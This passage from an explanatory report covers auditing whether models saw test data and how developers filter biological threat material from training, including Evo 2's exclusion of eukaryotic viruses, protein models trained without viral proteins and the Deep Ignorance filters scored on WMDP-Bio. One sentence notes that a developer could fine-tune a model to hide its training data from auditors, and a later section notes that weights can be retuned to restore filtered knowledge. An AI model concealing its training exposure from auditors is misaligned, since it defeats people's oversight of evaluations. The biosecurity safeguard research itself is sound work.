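In the main comparison, which used 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, one exposure raised the log-probability by 0.0221 per token, making a typical token about 2% more probable. The effect was clear on average, but it varied so much between documents that it rarely showed whether the model had seen a particular one. With a single threshold for all sources and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the main method detected 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined version detected 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each source raised this to 31.4%.

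Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 documents, of which 100 were in the training data. At the 3.8% rate, the method would correctly flag about 4 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 9 of the other 900, so most of the flagged documents would not have been in the training data.

Real auditors don't have a control model this good. Methods that used only the model itself ranked inserted documents above the others little more often than chance. Scientific papers that the researchers had left out of training also became more probable, by 0.0421 per token, because the new model had trained on other papers from the same source. Inserting a paper itself added a smaller gain of 0.0232. An auditor who sees a paper become more probable could therefore easily mistake familiarity with its domain for exposure to the paper.

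Detection is much easier when papers are repeated in the training data or tested as a group. With four to eight copies of each paper, the researchers could detect most inserted papers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. With single copies, they needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted group when the control model was the reference, and 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of OLMo 2. This is encouraging for audits of benchmarks, which contain hundreds of items, but auditors also need comparable items that the model certainly hasn't seen. Larger models may be easier to audit because they memorise more, though short test questions may be harder to detect than whole papers.

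### Why failing to recite proves little

A model that has never seen a test will almost never recite it, so recitation is strong evidence of exposure. Failure to recite is weak evidence against exposure, because models often can't recite tests they have seen.

Suppose, with invented figures, that models recite 20% of the tests they have seen and 0.1% of those they haven't, and that an auditor starts with a 50% probability of exposure. If the model recites the test, the odds of exposure become 0.2 ÷ 0.001, or 200 to 1. If it doesn't, they become 0.8 ÷ 0.999, or about 0.8 to 1, so the probability of exposure falls only to 44%.

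A model may fail to recite a test even when its training data included the questions in some form. The data may have contained each question only a few times, which can still be enough to raise the model's score, or only a translation or reworded copy. The prompt may also fail to elicit text the model memorized. Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer could fine-tune a model not to reveal its training data.

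Qin and colleagues state that finding no matches doesn't establish that the training data was clean. All four of their base models recited 0% of HellaSwag, but Meta's audit of Llama 2 had found enough HellaSwag text in the training data to suggest that it may have affected that model's score. It would be surprising if none of the four newer models had seen any HellaSwag text.

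## Biology deliberately left out of training: Evo 2 and filtered language models

A test may have been in a model's training data even if the model can't recite it. Researchers can be more confident that a model hasn't seen a domain if its developers removed that domain before training. If the model still does well on the domain, the ability came from other material, from text that the filter missed, or from clues in the test itself. Removing a domain is therefore the most direct test of transfer, provided that someone also trains a comparison model with the domain left in. Retraining CLIP without sketches and paintings was a test of this kind.

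Few developers would pay for a large training run just to study transfer, but some leave out biological material for safety. Knowledge about viruses that helps people develop vaccines could also help someone cause an outbreak. Once developers publish a model's weights (the learned values of its parameters), anyone can modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Some developers of open models therefore remove the riskiest material before training.

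### How Evo 2's developers left out viruses

Evo 2 is an open model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released with several partners in February 2025. It works much like a language model, but predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence instead of the next word piece. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a version with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms.

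Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including all animals, plants and fungi) but kept phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Much of this selection dates from OpenGenome, an earlier collection that they reused in full and whose curators had already excluded viruses of eukaryotes. According to *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, OpenGenome contains about 80,000 genomes of bacteria and similar microbes, and over 2 million sequences from phages and plasmids (small pieces of DNA that bacteria exchange).

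Evo 2 still saw some DNA from viruses that infect eukaryotes. Its training data included the human reference genome, about 8% of which consists of remnants of ancient viruses. The data also included DNA collected in bulk from places such as the sea and animal guts, which can contain fragments of unclassified viruses. The excluded domain is therefore best described as the known genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes.

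### Evo 2's scores on excluded and included DNA

In the first of three checks on the exclusion, Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 had high perplexity on the genomes of the excluded viruses. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts each next letter.

The second check used laboratory experiments that measure how mutations affect a protein. Evo 2 gave each mutated sequence a probability, and the researchers checked whether the less probable sequences produced proteins that worked less well. On nine sets of measurements from bacteria and similar microbes and six from humans, Evo 2 was competitive with leading protein models. On 18 sets from viruses that infect humans, the researchers found no correlation between a sequence's probability and how well its protein worked.

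Third, the researchers gave Evo 2 the beginning of a gene and compared its continuation with the real one. The continuations were highly accurate for genes from six very different species but essentially random for proteins from human viruses, even when the researchers tried to elicit those proteins.

These results suggest that Evo 2 transferred almost nothing to the excluded viruses from phages or from the viruses' hosts. But no second Evo 2 was trained with those viruses included, so, as Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the exclusion.

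Evo 2 might have done worse on viruses even if its training data had included them. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that the ESM family of protein models predicts viral proteins less well than proteins from cells, though better than random sequences. Evo 2's mutation tests also differed in a way that could have lowered the viral scores. Several DNA sequences can encode the same protein. For the bacterial and human proteins, the researchers used the DNA sequences from the original experiments. For the viral proteins, they had only the changes to the protein, so they encoded each change with the codon most common in human genes. Evo 2 scores DNA, so unnatural codons could have obscured a weak correlation.

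*Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* argues that many tests of Evo 2's generated sequences resemble recall tests, because the training data contained evolutionarily similar sequences. For example, the gene-completion test used genes that vary little between species. The Evo 2 researchers also showed that patterns inside the model could be used to mark genes in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. But that data contained about 15,000 eukaryotic genomes, probably including those of elephants, the mammoth's living relatives. The mammoth result is therefore much weaker evidence of transfer than a good score on the excluded viruses would have been.

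### Protein models trained with and without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues compared protein models trained with and without viral proteins. The models use the ESM-2 design and learn to fill in hidden amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. At each of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the team trained one model on a standard protein collection and others on versions of it without viral proteins, all for the same number of steps.

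They then compared the models' predictions with measured effects of mutations, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The table shows how much the average correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Rise, trained on all proteins | Rise, trained without viral proteins | Share of the rise kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
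| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

The 36% is an imprecise estimate of how much of the benefit of a larger model transferred to viruses from other proteins, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. It may also be too high, because this filter left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. A stricter filter removed those too, taking out 4.8% of the collection in total. The largest model trained this way still had an average correlation of 0.141 on viral proteins, so some transfer seems real. Many mutations probably damage proteins for the same reasons in any organism.

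Transfer between virus families was weaker than one might expect. When the researchers removed only some families from the training data, a model with 650 million parameters got worse mainly on those families, so training on the remaining viruses apparently did little to make up for the loss.

Filtering also reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size than the filtered ones. In the PaLM translation experiments, removing translations hurt the larger model less. This may be because other text could make up for the missing translations, whereas other proteins contain little information specific to a virus family.

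The researchers trained each model only once, so small differences between sizes could be chance. The viral averages also hide large differences. For the largest model, one virus family accounted for about 78% of the loss in predicting hidden amino acids. Given this comparison, the exclusion probably explains part of Evo 2's poor performance on viruses, but we can't tell how much because Evo 2 has a different design and was trained on DNA.

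### Filtering biology out of a language model's training text

A text corpus has no species labels, so developers have to find hazardous material by its content. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, with and without filtering their data this way. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data with more science and question-and-answer text.

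The filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 scientific papers related to biological threats. The second uses a small neural network, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, to select which flagged documents to remove.

The researchers tried several combinations. Their "strong filter" skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. Their "weak filter" did the same to the web documents but used both stages on the midtraining documents, removing 4.96% of them. They repeated some of the permitted text to keep the total amount of training constant. For the weak filter, they also replaced removed documents with flagged ones that the second stage had approved, to keep the share of scientific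 text similar.

On labelled test documents, the term list caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were targets, depending on the test set. That share is probably much lower for ordinary web text, because targets are far rarer there than in the larger test set, where they made up about 36% of documents. Another version of the filter, whose second stage removed only documents it rated as more likely hazardous than not, removed just 0.94% of the web text.

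A 2% miss rate can still leave a lot of text in the training data. The web data had about 410 million documents. If 1% of them were targets, a figure invented for illustration, about 82,000 would pass the filter. The true miss rate may also be higher, because the labelled examples were mostly scientific papers. To add variety, the researchers had a language model rewrite some of them as articles, lectures and exams.

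### Scores with and without the filter

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing would score 25%. Experts wrote the questions to measure knowledge related to biological threats but not itself dangerous, so the test is only a proxy for dangerous ability.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
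| 405 questions that other models could guess | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| 1,076 questions, without showing the options | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The filters did not clearly lower scores on the general tests (MMLU, PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag). The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from a 7-point gain on LAMBADA, which could be an effect of the replacement documents or ordinary variation between training runs.

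O'Brien and colleagues looked for guessable questions by giving three other language models the answer options without the question. These models chose the right option 50% to 55% of the time, and always picking the longest option scored 46%. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly. If the models had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20 questions (1,273 ÷ 4³), so the options in most of the 405 contain clues to the answer.

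The highest scorer of the three models had a reported training cutoff before WMDP-Bio's publication, so earlier exposure to the test is unlikely to explain its score. A model can also use real knowledge to recognise which option is a true statement, so the researchers may have excluded some questions that measure knowledge. But the remaining 868 questions still include some that only one or two of the models could guess.

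A stricter test left the options out of the prompt and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each answer separately. It excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer. On this test, the strongly filtered model did no better than chance.

The filtered models might also have scored lower because the filter had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 documents of general multiple-choice questions, screened with the same term list. Both models improved by about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed just under 10 points, so a lack of such practice doesn't explain it.

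But the term list came from the same collection of papers as some of the test's questions, so the filter was unusually well matched to this test. The drop may therefore overstate how much the filter would lower scores on a test based on other sources.

### What a score left after filtering can mean

On the 868 harder-to-guess questions, the strongly filtered model scored 34.7%, about 10 points above chance. Some of that margin could be transfer from permitted biology, since knowledge of how cells work can help rule out implausible answers. Some could also come from hazardous text that passed the filter or from remaining clues in the options, so the full 10 points can't be attributed to transfer.

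The results with the answer options hidden suggest that clues in the options matter a good deal. The unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance on the 868 questions and 11 points above chance when the options were hidden. The filtered model scored 10 points above chance on the 868 questions. If that margin had shrunk in the same proportion, about 6 points would have remained, but the model scored no better than chance when the options were hidden. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ.

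The strong filter removed nearly twice as much midtraining data as the weak filter, yet the two resulting models scored within a point of each other. The documents that only the strong filter removed therefore seem to have added little to the score. The comparison is limited evidence about missed text, though, because both filters start with the same term list. Neither would remove a hazardous document that contained none of the listed terms.

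The most useful further comparison would be with a model whose training data had all biology replaced by an equal amount of other text. Whatever that model scored above 25% would come from clues and general reasoning. The difference between its score and the filtered model's would come from permitted biology or text the filter missed. Researchers could separate those two by searching the filtered corpus again with a method that doesn't depend on the term list, removing what they find, and retraining.

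In an invented example, the filtered model scores 35%, the model retrained after the second search 34%, and the model without any biology 30%. Missed text would account for 1 point, transfer from permitted biology for 4, and clues for 5. Researchers would need several training runs of each kind before interpreting differences this small, since 868 questions give a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

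### Whether the exclusion lasts

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering was much harder to undo than safeguards added after training. However, Maiwald and colleagues found that someone with a protein model's weights could restore nearly all of the lost performance at modest cost. A measurement of transfer in a filtered model therefore applies only to the version tested.

A filtered model can also use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write another 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. The filtered models evidently lacked particular facts but could still understand biological text, a skill they must have learned largely from permitted material.

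The researchers consider this less worrying when the information is easy to find, because a person could read it without the model's help. For models that stay on a company's servers, it could even be useful, since the company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material. A test of transfer, however, must keep the excluded domain out of prompts and search results as well as training data. This also applies to DNA models, since Arc Institute's March 2026 update, *Evo 2*, reports that Evo 2 can learn from examples in its prompt, much as large language models do.

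Filtering seems to work better for facts than for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. They suspect that a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from many kinds of text, whereas a precise scientific fact comes from only a few documents.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping hazardous sentences in the training data and putting a special marker in front of them. This is meant to teach a model what to refuse without removing knowledge useful to legitimate science. If such a model refused to answer questions on a hazardous-knowledge test, it might score as low as a filtered model even though it had seen the domain. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that developers left the material out.
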